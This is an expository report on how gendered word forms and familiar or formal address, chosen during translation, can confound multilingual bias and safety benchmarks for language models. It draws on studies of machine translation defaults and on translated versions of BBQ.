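# Grammatical gender and formal address as confounds in translated bias and safety tests

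## What English leaves open and other languages must decide

A bias or safety test for a language model consists of prompts and a rule for scoring the model's responses. Bias tests produce a bias score, which measures how closely the model's answers, or the probabilities it gives to words, follow a stereotype. Each test defines its own score. Safety tests often report a refusal rate, the share of test prompts that the model declines to answer. Researchers wrote most of these tests, including the question set BBQ, in English, and work in other languages relies heavily on existing tests. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviews 106 studies of bias in multilingual or non-English models, 61 of which used at least some material adapted from an earlier test.

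A translator of such a test has to add information. "I'm tired" could come from anyone, but Italian has *sono stanco* for a man and *sono stanca* for a woman, and no equally plain third option. "Are you sure?" could be addressed to a friend or a judge, but Italian uses a different verb form for each. Wherever the grammar requires it, the translator, human or machine, makes choices that the author of the English prompt never made, and the translated prompt then seems to come from a particular kind of person. So when a model scores worse in Italian than in English, the model may be more biased in Italian, or the Italian wording may suggest a kind of person that the English did not.

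### Grammatical and referential gender

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes (masculine, feminine, sometimes neuter) with which articles, adjectives or verbs must agree. In *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures (a database that compares grammars across the world), Corbett treats agreement as the only test for gender. In his Russian example, the verb "lay" is *ležal* when the subject is a magazine, *ležala* when it is a book and *ležalo* when it is a letter. A noun's ending is not enough to establish its gender, since *djadja* ("uncle") ends like a typical feminine noun but takes masculine agreement. Pairs like "poet" and "poetess" don't give English a gender system, because no article or adjective changes to agree with them.

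Referential gender is the gender of the person a word refers to. In words for people, it usually matches grammatical gender, so the two are easy to confuse. The Spanish noun *persona* is the standard example of the difference, because it is feminine whoever it refers to. In *Carlos es una persona tranquila* ("Carlos is a calm person"), the article and adjective are feminine to agree with *persona*, even though Carlos is a man. In *Carlos está cansado* ("Carlos is tired"), the adjective is masculine to agree with *Carlos*.

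*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) describes the same division in French. Gender links the words in a sentence by making them agree with the noun, and in nouns for people it also helps convey who the person is. Only the second function matters for a bias test. Counting feminine endings in a Spanish test would include many from sentences about *la persona*, where they don't show the person's gender. In this report, "gender marking" therefore means a word form that shows the gender of the speaker, the addressee or someone talked about. *Cansado* in the sentence about Carlos fits this definition, but *tranquila* doesn't.

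### Which languages mark it, and where

Somewhat over half of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample have no grammatical gender. Among those that do, English is unusual because its only evidence of gender is the choice between pronouns such as "he" and "she". Finnish doesn't make that distinction, so "He was timid" and "She was timid", a pair Gamboa and colleagues cite, both become *Hän oli arka*. Basque also has no gender in Corbett's sense, with neither noun genders nor separate words for "he" and "she". But in its most familiar register the verb marks the listener's gender, so a translator using that register must know whether the listener is a man or a woman: "I have come" is *etorri nauk* to a man and *etorri naun* to a woman.

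*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski et al., 2025) sorts 30 European languages by how they mark gender, for a multilingual stereotype test. Twenty mark it on nouns, adjectives or verbs. Six, including English, Dutch and Swedish, mark it only on pronouns, and Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish don't mark it at all. The twenty differ in which words they mark. Germans of any gender can say *ich bin müde* ("I'm tired"), because an adjective in that position doesn't change, but "I'm a teacher" requires *Lehrer* or *Lehrerin*. Spanish and French mark such adjectives too, and Italian and the Slavic languages also mark some verb forms.

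Even within one language, whether a translation reveals the speaker's gender depends on the sentence. Rowe and colleagues translate "I started my own company when I was 18" into Italian as *Ho fondato la mia azienda quando avevo 18 anni*, which fits any speaker. "I gave up easily" begins *Mi sono arreso* for a man and *Mi sono arresa* for a woman. The two sentences differ because Italian forms some past tenses with "have" and others with "be", and after "be" the participle agrees with the subject. A translated test will thus contain an unplanned mix of items that reveal the speaker's gender and items that don't.

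A sentence can show the gender of the speaker, the addressee or a third party. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I am emotional", which in Slovak is *Som emotívny* from a man and *Som emotívna* from a woman. The paper lists adjectives, past-tense verbs ("I cried" in Russian) and modal verbs ("I should" in Croatian) as places where Slavic languages tend to mark the speaker's gender. Closely related languages still differ, as "I like" shows the speaker's gender in Slovak (*mám rád* or *mám rada*) but not in Russian.

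Some languages mark the gender of the person addressed, and in a chatbot prompt "you" is often the model itself. Translating "Are you sure?" into Italian therefore means choosing between the masculine *sicuro* and the feminine *sicura* for the model. Gender marking is most familiar for people being talked about. The English "nurse" becomes *infirmier* or *infirmière* in French, and the article has to agree.

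First- and second-person pronouns rarely mark gender. Berg (2023), in *Gender marking in the first-person singular*, checked grammars of more than 1,750 languages, questioned native speakers of another 25, and found 115 languages that mark the speaker's gender somewhere. Only 30 do it in the word for "I". Siewierska, in *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, similarly found that 20 of 378 languages distinguish gender in a first- or second-person pronoun. Hebrew is one of the few widely spoken languages whose word for "you" marks gender, with *ata* for a man and *at* for a woman. Where the pronoun doesn't show gender, adjectives and verb endings may. Berg found adjectives fully consistent across persons, so a language that marks gender on "tired" in "I am tired" should also mark it on "sure" in "you are sure". His detailed data come mostly from Indo-European languages, and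 he calls them suggestive, but people most often translate bias tests into those languages.

To explain why so few languages mark the speaker's gender, Berg considers a redundancy hypothesis, on which marking adds nothing because the listener can see and hear who is talking, and an identity hypothesis, on which speakers sometimes want to present themselves as a man or a woman. The redundancy hypothesis assumes a conversation in which the listener can see or hear the speaker, which a model reading a typed prompt cannot do. The last letter of *stanca* may be the model's only evidence of the user's gender, so it matters more there than it would in a face-to-face conversation.

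When a person's gender is unknown or a group is mixed, many gendered languages use the masculine, a convention called the masculine default. Jourdan and colleagues trace the idea of a "neutral" masculine in French to a linguistic tradition in line with the conservative advice of the Académie française. They dispute the common excuse that feminine forms don't exist, since many appear in the earliest French texts. Gamboa and colleagues note that in Icelandic the masculine *hjúkrunarfræðingur* is the usual word for a nurse of either gender, although a feminine word is available.

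Because the masculine form is the default, it is weaker evidence of a person's gender than the feminine form. A feminine form normally refers to a woman, but a masculine form may refer to a man or leave the gender unspecified. In a real conversation, speakers usually know their own gender, so *sono stanco* ("I am tired") ordinarily means that the speaker is a man. A translated test item has no real speaker. If a translator writes *stanco* only because the English gave no reason to write *stanca*, the sentence looks the same as one spoken by a man.

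### Familiar and formal address

The other choice is the form of address, which reflects the relationship between the two parties. It can be a choice between familiar and formal words for "you", such as French *tu* and *vous*, or between whole styles of speech. English once had "thou" as well as "you".

In the classic account, *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), Brown and Gilman write T for the familiar pronoun and V for the polite one, after Latin *tu* and *vos*, and argue that European usage has followed two rules. Under the power rule usage is unequal, with the superior saying T and receiving V, as between medieval nobles and commoners or between parents and children. Under the solidarity rule both sides use the same form, T if they are close or alike and V if they are not. The rules conflict, for example, with a waiter, who is inferior in power but a stranger, or an elder brother,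 who is superior but close. By the twentieth century, usage in such cases largely followed the solidarity rule. Brown and Gilman asked students visiting Boston in 1957–58 which pronoun each person uses in six such relationships. Unequal usage made up 11% of the French answers, 12% of the German and 27% of the Italian. The sample was small and narrow, with 50 Frenchmen, 20 Germans and 11 Italians, all from upper-middle-class families.

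In their 1960 results, unequal address survived best between master and servant in all three languages. This matters for chatbots because an AI assistant resembles a servant in some ways, and a colleague or a stranger behind a counter in others. A user who writes *tu* to it may be treating it as an equal or as a servant. A single prompt doesn't settle which, because the difference lies in whether the assistant answers with *tu* or the formal pronoun.

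Languages also differ in when speakers use the formal pronoun. Helmbrecht notes in *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* that a new son-in-law keeps saying *vous* to his mother-in-law in French but says *du* in German. Russian speakers can switch from the familiar form to the polite one and back for effect, while two Germans who have agreed on *du* can't return to *Sie*. A test that uses the formal pronoun throughout therefore implies somewhat different relationships in French, German and Russian.

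Polite speakers of Korean and Japanese avoid "you". They use a title or a name, or leave the person out, and show politeness in the verb instead. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean in-car assistants, counts six speech levels in Korean and tests models on three of them: casual *hae*, polite *haeyo* and formal *hapsyo*. "I'm tired" is *pigonhae*, *pigonhaeyo* or *pigonhamnida*. Japanese has a similar contrast between plain *tsukareta* and polite *tsukaremashita*. Because the sentence ending marks the level, a Korean speaker has to pick one even to remark that it's raining, while a French speaker making the same remark doesn't have to choose between *tu* and *vous*.

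The endings are also easy to misjudge. When Jeong and colleagues relied on language models alone to identify a reply's level, the models agreed with human annotators 69% of the time. Adding a simple check of the sentence endings raised agreement to 94%. English translations lose the distinction, so a researcher who reviews a Korean test through its back-translation won't see it.

How common are such systems? In Helmbrecht's sample of 207 languages, 136 make no politeness distinction in "you", 49 have two levels, 15 have more than two, and 7 avoid the pronoun. By that measure English is ordinary. The picture changes with the languages for which companies build assistants. FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022), in *MASSIVE*, had professional translators render English voice-assistant commands into 50 further versions, Mandarin twice, for 51 in all. Their counts are as follows:

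| Politeness in second-person pronouns | Versions in MASSIVE |
|---|---|
| Two levels, familiar and formal | 21 |
| More than two levels | 8 |
| Polite speakers avoid the pronoun | 7 |
| No data | 11 |
| No distinction (the remainder) | 4 |

Eleven languages have no data. Of the other 40, all but English, Hebrew, Albanian and Swahili have some system of formal address, which makes 36. These figures cover only pronouns, so Korean and Japanese are classed as languages that avoid pronouns for politeness, and their speech levels are not counted.

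One English command in the MASSIVE material begins "can you change the light colors". The French version in the instructions to workers begins *pouvez-vous*, so whoever translated it chose the formal *vous* for addressing a device that controls lights. Commands without "you" require the same choice, because the form of the imperative also changes. In Italian, "Write an email" is *Scrivi un'email* in familiar address and *Scriva un'email* in formal address.

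### One English prompt, eight Italian ones

A user might send an assistant the prompt "I'm tired. Are you sure?" Italian has two forms of "tired" for the speaker, two forms of "sure" for the addressee, and two forms of address. Any combination is grammatical, so the prompt has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 variants in Italian. A variant is one of the grammatical versions that a single English test item can have in another language.

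Each variant has an implied persona, which is what the wording suggests about the user, the assistant or their relationship. The last column gives readings that an Italian speaker might plausibly reach, not measured effects on a model.

| Variant | User | Assistant | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sono stanco. Sei sicuro?* | man | male | A man and a male friend or colleague; or, through the masculine default, nobody in particular |
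| *Sono stanco. Sei sicura?* | man | female | A man and a woman he knows well, or a female helper he does not address as an equal |
| *Sono stanca. Sei sicuro?* | woman | male | A woman and a male friend or partner; or a woman using an app whose gender she left at the default |
| *Sono stanca. Sei sicura?* | woman | female | Two women on close terms |
| *Sono stanco. Lei è sicuro?* | man | male | A male customer and a male clerk or adviser; the default may account for both endings |
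| *Sono stanco. Lei è sicura?* | man | female | A man consulting a woman in a professional role |
| *Sono stanca. Lei è sicuro?* | woman | male | A woman questioning a male official or doctor |
| *Sono stanca. Lei è sicura?* | woman | female | A woman and a female professional who keep their distance |

The Italian formal pronoun *Lei* is also the word for "she". Many languages form a polite "you" from existing pronouns in this way; Wang (2023), in *Honorifics without [HON]*, gives the examples of French, which uses the plural, and German, which uses the third person plural. In Italian the adjective still agrees with the addressee's actual gender, so a man is addressed as *Lei è sicuro*. But Italians often drop the pronoun, and *È sicuro?* can also mean "Is he sure?" or "Is it certain?", so a formal version may differ from the informal one in clarity as well as tone. A translator can avoid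 some of these choices by rewording, though this can change the meaning. *Ho sonno*, for example, doesn't show the speaker's gender, but it means "I'm sleepy".

The same prompt has a different number of variants in other languages. German has two, *Bist du sicher?* and *Sind Sie sicher?*, because neither adjective changes with gender. Hebrew has four because it marks two genders for each party and has no polite pronoun. Korean has three if one counts only the speech levels in LoCar and uses the same level in both sentences. Longer prompts can have more variants. In Italian, adding a sentence about a friend of unstated gender would raise the number from eight to sixteen.

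### How the choice gets into the score

A confound is a factor that varies together with the one under study, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of the factor under study. A researcher who compares English with Italian intends to vary only the language. But if the Italian test uses only *Sono stanco. Sei sicuro?* ("I'm tired. Are you sure?"), the researcher has also replaced an unspecified user with what looks like a man on familiar terms with a male assistant. If the scores then differ, the researcher cannot tell from them which change was responsible.

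Some notation makes the problem easier to handle. Let S(L,v) be a model's score in language L on variant v. It can be a bias score or a refusal rate. Let m(L) be the average over all variants in that language, and p(L,v) the amount by which one variant departs from that average. Then

S(L,v) = m(L) + p(L,v).

This is true by definition, and the values of p add up to zero across the variants. A published comparison usually rests on one variant in L and on the English original, so the reported gap is

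S(L,v) − S(English) = m(L) − S(English) + p(L,v).

The last term, p, comes from the translator's choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a bias score of 40 in English and that its scores on the eight Italian variants, in the order of the table above, are 50, 46, 42, 40, 44, 40, 38 and 36. A team whose translator chose the first variant would report that the model is 10 points more biased in Italian, while a team with the last variant would report that it is 4 points less biased. The Italian average is 42, only 2 points above the English score, so p is 8 points for the first team and −6 for the second.

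m(L) weights all variants equally. If nearly all Italian users write *tu* to their assistants, an average weighted by real usage might be the better baseline. Even after averaging over variants, m(L) − S(English) can't be attributed entirely to model bias, because it still includes everything else that changed in translation, such as a word that sounds harsher than the original or a stereotype that Italians don't hold.

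In a large test, the errors from translation choices tend to cancel if the choices are random. If every item had the eight scores above and the translator picked a variant at random each time, the average of p over 1,000 items would typically be within a few tenths of a point of zero. But a translator who follows the masculine default and a fixed policy on *tu* picks the same variant every time, so p stays at 8 points no matter how many items are translated that way.

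## What translation systems choose when English is silent

Errors from translation choices cancel out only if the choices are random, and translation systems' choices mostly aren't. Since 2018, researchers have had these systems translate thousands of sentences that don't specify a person's gender and counted which choices they made. Others have done the same with sentences that don't specify the form of address.

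### How a preference becomes a rule

A neural translation system writes its output piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given the source sentence and the output so far, and a decoding rule selects one. The usual rule takes the most likely piece or searches for the most likely whole sentence. Suppose that for "I'm tired" an Italian system gives the masculine *Sono stanco* a probability of 70% and the feminine *Sono stanca* 30%. The usual rule will produce the masculine form every time, not 70% of the time, because that form is more likely.

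Language models can also sample, drawing the next piece at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. At T = 1 the masculine form stays at 70%. At T = 0.5 its share is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, and as T approaches 0 the share approaches 100%. Anyone who wants a reproducible translation has a good reason to set T to 0, but then the masculine form again appears ten times out of ten.

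The probabilities also depend on what the sentence is about. Suppose the masculine form gets 90% for an engineer, 55% for a teacher and 20% for a nurse. A system that outputs the most likely form will make every engineer and teacher a man and every nurse a woman. Teachers at 55% get the same output as engineers at 90%. A system can therefore produce text that is far more skewed than its training data, even if its probabilities match that data exactly.

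### Occupations and the male default

In an early large study, *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into simple sentences in 12 languages whose pronoun leaves the gender open, such as the Hungarian for "he or she is an engineer". Google Translate's English versions used a male pronoun in 58.9% of cases, a female pronoun in 11.8% and a neutral one in 15.9%. The team could not extract a pronoun from the rest. The split was 72% male to 4% female for science and engineering jobs, and 50% to 23% for healthcare jobs.

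Test writers usually translate from English rather than into it, but in both cases the system has to supply a gender that the source lacks.

The results varied widely by source language. Of the sentences translated from Hungarian, 34% used "she", but practically none of those from Japanese did, although the job titles were the same. Basque sentences mostly came out neutral. The researchers also tested 21 adjectives. "Guilty" never produced a female pronoun, while "shy" produced four female pronouns and three male ones. The adjective results are weak evidence because the percentages for each adjective correspond to only 11 translations.

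Women made up about 36% of the workers in an average occupation on the list, three times the share of female pronouns. Prates and colleagues write that the male default still lacks a clear justification. The decoding rule partly explains it, because a system that always outputs the likelier pronoun will use "he" for any job in which men are even a modest majority. But the rule doesn't explain the results for jobs that women dominate, such as healthcare support, where 87% of the workers were women and Google Translate still used "he" for 44% of the sentences and "she" for 25%.

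In *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019) separate two causes of gender bias, frequency and stereotype. Men appear more often in the training text, which pushes every sentence towards "he". The text also associates particular jobs and traits with men or women, which pushes some sentences towards "he" and others towards "she". The researchers combined 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions with two Korean expressions for "he or she" and two levels of politeness, making 4,236 sentences, and ran them through Google Translate and two Korean services, Naver Papago and Kakao.

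In sentences about occupations, Kakao used a female pronoun only 1.5% of the time, for jobs such as nursing and design. The frequency effect explains most of this. Google used female pronouns more often, in 6.9% of sentences, but for jobs such as fashion designer and hairdresser. Cho and colleagues point out that a higher share of "she" can therefore mean more stereotyping. Unlike the other two, Papago made many researchers and engineers female and cooks male, and the team suspects that its developers had adjusted it by hand.

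To compare the services, the team used an index built from the shares of female (p_w), male (p_m) and neutral (p_n) translations:

P = √(p_w × p_m + p_n).

P is 1 if every translation is neutral and 0 if all are male or all are female. An even split between "he" and "she" gives √0.25, or 0.5. Google averaged 0.30 over seven sets of sentences, Papago 0.25 and Kakao 0.12. The index can give random and stereotyped choices the same score. A system that picks "he" or "she" at random for each sentence scores 0.5, and so does one that makes every engineer male and every nurse female, if the two groups are the same size. This matters to test writers because only the random errors cancel out over a long test.

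Researchers disagree about how a fair system should translate such sentences. Cho and colleagues want neutral wording or an even split. Prates and colleagues accept an uneven split as long as it doesn't exaggerate the real one. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, define an optimal translator as one that uses "she" whenever women are the majority in a job. This applies the likeliest-form rule to employment figures. They compared Google's translations from Hungarian with Hungarian and US employment data and with a survey in which 1,000 Hungarians rated jobs as masculine or feminine. The translations were closer to the survey than to the employment data. Adding an adjective, as in "a very bad doctor", mattered less than the occupation.

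Settling this dispute wouldn't help someone translating a bias test, because even guesses that all match the census add a gender that the English item didn't have. If the guesses instead match people's beliefs about which gender does a job, they reproduce the stereotypes that the test is supposed to measure in the model.

In December 2018 Google began showing both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries. It admitted that by giving only one translation per query, the system had "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed". In 2020 Farkas and Németh found that both translations appeared only for single sentences and only when translating into English. Someone who uploaded a whole test as a document still got one version of each item.

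### Ignoring a gender and inventing one

A translation system can get a person's gender wrong in two ways. It can ignore a gender that the source states, as when "the doctor finished her shift" is translated with a male doctor, or it can add a gender where the source states none. A prompt like "I'm tired" can only lead to the second error, but the best-known benchmark mostly tests for the first.

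*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky et al., 2019) introduced WinoMT, a benchmark assembled from two English test sets. Each of its 3,888 sentences mentions two people by occupation and uses a pronoun to refer to one of them. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" is the developer, so a correct Spanish or German translation uses a feminine form for the developer. A program finds the word for the developer in the translation and checks whether its grammatical gender matches the pronoun. Translation systems at the time made more errors when the pronoun went against the gender stereotype of the job. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) added Czech and Polish to the original eight target languages.

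Those scores describe systems that have since been superseded, and they never showed much about how systems translate English that leaves gender unspecified. According to *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020), 1,826 WinoMT sentences have a male pronoun, 1,822 have a female one and only 240 have a neutral one. About 94% of WinoMT therefore measures whether a system preserves a gender that the English states, and a system could do this perfectly while still translating every speaker of unspecified gender as a man.

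The two errors can also be hard to tell apart from the source and final translation alone. In *Gender Lost In Translation*, Cabrera and Niehues (2023) studied translation between Italian and French through a third language. An Italian sentence for "I felt alienated" shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman, but its English translation doesn't, so a system that goes through English has to guess when it produces the French. If it guesses wrong, it will seem to have ignored a stated gender, even though the English sentence it translated from didn't state one. When speakers talked about themselves, an intermediate language with more gender marking preserved their gender more fairly. The same loss can occur when, for example, someone translates a Spanish bias test into Hebrew from its English version.

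### What language models do with a silent source

The FairTranslate dataset by Jourdan and colleagues separates the two errors. It covers 62 occupations with 13 base sentences each, and every sentence has a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive French version (with forms such as *un.e ingénieur.e*), which makes 2,418 pairs. In five of the 13 sentences, the English gives no hint of gender, so "An engineer works at an industrial site" appears three times, each time with a different French reference.

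Jourdan and colleagues scored the translations of those sentences with BLEU, which measures how many words and word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, scored 41.3 against the masculine references, 36.7 against the feminine and 35.2 against the inclusive. The model's French was closest to the masculine version, and because the English is identical in all three cases, harder sentences can't explain the differences.

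Across the dataset, Gemma2-2B overwhelmingly used the masculine form of the occupation, even when the English had "she" or a singular "they". The masculine versions scored highest for all four models in the study, including the much larger Llama3.3-70B. For Gemma2-2B, this was true even of occupations held mostly by women.

A test writer could ask for a neutral translation. Jourdan and colleagues tried this by adding an instruction to translate without gender bias, a list of inclusive French forms, or both. Of 806 sentences that called for inclusive French, Llama3.3-70B used an inclusive marker in none without these additions and in 86 with both. Mistral-7B went from none to two. None of the four models tested is recent, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Even then, *un.e ingénieur.e* would convey something the English doesn't, because the spelling suggests that the writer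 has a view on inclusive language.

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tests stronger models on translation from Basque, a genderless language. The team translated WinoMT into Basque, which removed the gender stated in the English. Many sentences that had differed only in "he" or "she" became identical, and removing duplicates left 1,827 sentences. Fifteen systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google Translate, then translated the Basque into Spanish, and all but one also translated it into French.

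All the systems favoured masculine forms. The skew was strongest for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women among Basque workers. Masculine forms for this job appeared, on average across the systems, more than twenty times as often as the employment figures would predict. The skew was milder for receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers. Nurse was the only occupation for which several systems consistently used mostly feminine forms. Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the occupations from the translations with 95.5% accuracy in a manual check of 100 sentences, so extraction errors can't account for a pattern this strong.

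The systems differed more in how closely their choices followed the real labour market. For Spanish, the correlation between a job's share of feminine translations and its share of women was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B. Murillo and colleagues treat a higher correlation as better alignment with reality, which is reasonable for a translation service but can be a drawback for a test writer. A system with a low correlation and a strong male default gives nearly every item the same masculine persona, whereas one with a higher correlation varies the persona's gender with the occupation, which makes it more likely that the test will confuse the effect of a person's job with that of their gender.

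*ConGA* (2026), which presents guidelines for marking up gender in translations, also found a male default in the two recent models it tested. Where the English gave no clue to gender, both translated far more people as men than as women. TANDO, an older collection of Basque–Spanish test sets by Gete and colleagues, covers register as well as gender. According to Murillo and colleagues, it starts from Basque sentences without gender and compares translations against masculine and feminine Spanish references.

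Murillo and colleagues also tested the reverse direction, translation into Basque, where the system has no gender to choose. They used FLORES+Gender, a set of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, each in a masculine and a feminine version, to check whether systems translate sentences about women less well. Nearly all the differences were small and not statistically significant. This is mildly good news for anyone translating a test with explicitly male and female items, since a drop in quality for one gender would also be a confound.

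Most of this evidence concerns a third person with a job. In chatbot prompts, the unspecified gender is more often that of "I" or "you", and the prompt may not mention an occupation. The stereotype datasets GEST and EuroGEST, made by Pikuliak, Rowe and their colleagues, do use first-person sentences. Still, the male default could be much stronger or weaker for "I'm tired" or "Are you sure?" than for engineers and housekeepers.

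### Familiar or formal by default

No form of address is the default across languages in the way that male is for gender. Garcia and Firat (2022), in *Using natural language prompts for machine translation*, used Google Translate to translate 100 English news sentences containing "you" into five languages. Native speakers marked each translation as formal, familiar or neither. Each language's score is the number of formal translations minus the number of familiar ones, so it can range from −100 to 100.

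| Target language | Plain sentence | With "Your majesty:" in front |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −34 | 89 |
| French | −6 | 11 |
| Turkish | 23 | 59 |
| German | 40 | 74 |
| Telugu | 93 | 99 |

The same sentences came out mainly familiar in Spanish and almost entirely formal in Telugu, so a test translated this way would imply a different relationship in each language. The French score of −6 is harder to interpret because it could come from 47 formal and 53 familiar translations, or from six familiar ones and 94 with no "you" at all.

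Putting "Your majesty:" before the sentence, then deleting its translation, made the output more formal in every language. Garcia and Firat meant this as a way to control the system, but it also shows how much the surrounding words affect formality. Test items already contain such words, so a prompt that mentions a judge or a professor may be translated formally, and one that mentions a roommate informally, without anyone having chosen the level of formality.

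Google Translate mixed formal and informal address when it translated a single English test set into German. The test set came from CoCoA-MT, a collection by Nădejde and colleagues that was used in a 2022 shared task at the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT), where systems had to produce a requested level of formality. *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024) describes CoCoA-MT as pairing English sentences with a formal and an informal translation in eight languages, with about 1,000 examples for each. The phrases that make a translation formal or informal are marked, so a program can check which of them a system has produced. Garcia, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation*, ran Google Translate on the English–German part with no control over formality. Its output matched the formal version 62.7% of the time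 and the informal version 37.3%. A German test set with that mixture would address the assistant as *Sie* in about five of every eight items and as *du* in the rest.

Controlling the form of address is much easier than getting a gender-neutral translation. Garcia, Bansal and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter model five sample translations before each sentence. It produced the formal version 84.9% of the time with formal samples and the informal version 85.5% of the time with informal ones. A specially trained entry to the shared task reached 93.6% for formal and 77.4% for informal. *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models* (2022), which describes that approach, reports that training on both versions of the same sentence made the formal and informal outputs differ more clearly. *Sockeye 3* (2022), a paper on a translation toolkit, reports good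 control from training with a formality label in front of the source sentence.

When the five samples were formal but the desired output was informal, accuracy fell to about 15%, so the model followed the samples. A researcher who includes a few good translations in a prompt to show the preferred style has probably also fixed the form of address for the entire test, perhaps without noticing.

Speaker gender can be steered in a similar way. Cabrera and Niehues describe a method by Moryossef and colleagues that puts a phrase such as "she said to them" before the sentence and removes its translation afterwards. This produces more feminine forms, but it can also change other words, so the masculine and feminine versions may differ in more than gender.

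Describing the situation in ordinary language gives less uniform results than naming a form. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested the Google model Gemma-3-27B on CoCoA-MT with free-text instructions about audience and purpose. When the text was meant for an online forum, the model chose different forms in different languages, in line with local habits. This is sensible translation, and the paper argues that a benchmark with one correct answer for all languages misses it. But "translate this as a forum post" is a less precise instruction than "use *du*" for a test that is supposed to hold the relationship constant across languages.

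### What GPT-4.5 did with an English email

Formality in Japanese involves more than a pronoun, so control is harder to define. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails from an American employee to a supervisor. One asked for a deadline extension, and another declined an invitation to an evening event. They tried three prompts, all at temperature 0. The first only asked for a translation into Japanese. The second named the reader as a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite tone, and the third added a paragraph of rules on Japanese business etiquette.

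With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the first names from the English emails and added the respectful suffix *-san* or *-sama* to the supervisor's. Japanese business etiquette calls for the family name and a job title. The resulting persona mixed an American habit of address with a Japanese marker of respect. When the prompt named the reader, the model switched to family names, and when the prompt included etiquette rules, it also used titles. All three versions dropped nearly every "I" and "you", as is normal in Japanese.

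Fifty native speakers, 41 of them women, then rated the 15 translations on a seven-point scale. Average appropriateness was 5.52 with the plain prompt, 5.72 when the prompt named the reader and 5.83 with the etiquette rules. Average willingness to do what the email asked was 5.41, 5.55 and 5.64, respectively. Only the difference between the plain prompt and the etiquette rules was statistically significant for both measures. Readers found the plain translations acceptable, and the gains from a better prompt were small. The study covers five emails and one model.

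The fuller prompts also changed what the emails said. With the etiquette rules, the request for an extension gained a phrase, absent from the English, blaming the writer's own failure to check. Intensifiers, mostly in apologies and thanks, rose from six in the English emails to 12 under each of the two longer prompts. Lines thanking the supervisor in advance for agreeing disappeared. A test prompt translated this way might fit Japanese norms better but be a different request, more apologetic and less presumptuous than the English one. If a model then responded differently, the politeness of the Japanese wording or the added apology could explain the difference.

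Gender and formality may also interact. Cho and colleagues tested translation into English of Korean sentences that used either the casual *kyay* or the more formal *ku salam* ("that person") for "he or she". Google Translate used a female pronoun for 20% of the sentences with *kyay* and none of those with *ku salam*. For Papago, the figures were 19% and 0.1%. Cho and colleagues suspect this is because formal text, such as news and technical reports, is more often about men. Making the whole sentence polite with the ending *-yo* had much less effect. The study didn't test translation out of English, but if the same association holds there, a researcher who asks for formal Italian may get more masculine forms along with more *Lei*.

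### The persona of a machine-translated test

A machine translation system translates each test item separately, so the implied user may change from one item to the next. The user in item 12 may be a man who says *du*, and the user in item 13 a woman who says *Sie*. These changes follow the content of the items, and how they distort the test results depends on how the system tends to choose gender and formality.

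Suppose a test asks a model for salary advice. One item reads "I'm an engineer. How big a raise should I ask for?" and another replaces "an engineer" with "a nurse". In this invented example, the model suggests 8% for the engineer and 5% for the nurse in English, a gap of 3 points. In German it starts from the same figures, but adds half a point for a man and subtracts half a point for a woman.

If the translation system always uses the masculine, the German answers are 8.5% and 5.5%. Both are half a point too high, but the gap between the jobs is still 3 points. If the system follows the stereotype, it writes *Ich bin Ingenieur* for the engineer and *Ich bin Krankenschwester*, the traditional word for a female nurse, for the nurse. The answers are 8.5% and 4.5%, and the gap is 4 points. The model seems to favour engineers over nurses more in German than in English, although the extra point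 comes entirely from the gender the translation added. Testing more occupations won't remove this effect as long as the system keeps matching gender to job.

Traits, like jobs, can affect which gender a translation system chooses. If "I'm shy" tends to come out feminine and "I'm proud" masculine, a test that compares how a model responds to shy and proud users also compares how it responds to women and men. Retranslating the test with the same system and settings will usually reproduce these choices, and translating it back into English hides them, as it hides Korean speech levels.

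## What happened when bias question sets were translated

Teams that adapt a test to a new language and read the translations one by one are best placed to notice a wrong gender form. Several have published their findings, and most of these worked on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Parrish and colleagues released BBQ in English in 2022, and others have since adapted it to at least ten languages.

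### How BBQ measures bias

BBQ has 58,492 multiple-choice items in nine categories, such as age, religion and gender identity. They come from 325 templates, short texts with slots for words like "man" and "woman". *GenderAlign* (2024) reproduces one item in which a board meeting can't start on time because a man and a woman are late. The question is "Who is the secretary?", and the possible answers are the man, the woman and some version of "unknown".

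This context is ambiguous because it doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct, and a model that picks the woman is presumably relying on a stereotype. A disambiguated context adds the missing information. In half of the disambiguated contexts the facts fit the stereotype, and in the other half they contradict it, which tests whether a model still gives the stereotyped answer when the facts rule it out. Each context comes with two questions, one about who fits the stereotype and one about who doesn't, so a model that always picks the man gives a stereotyped answer to one and a counter-stereotyped answer to the other.

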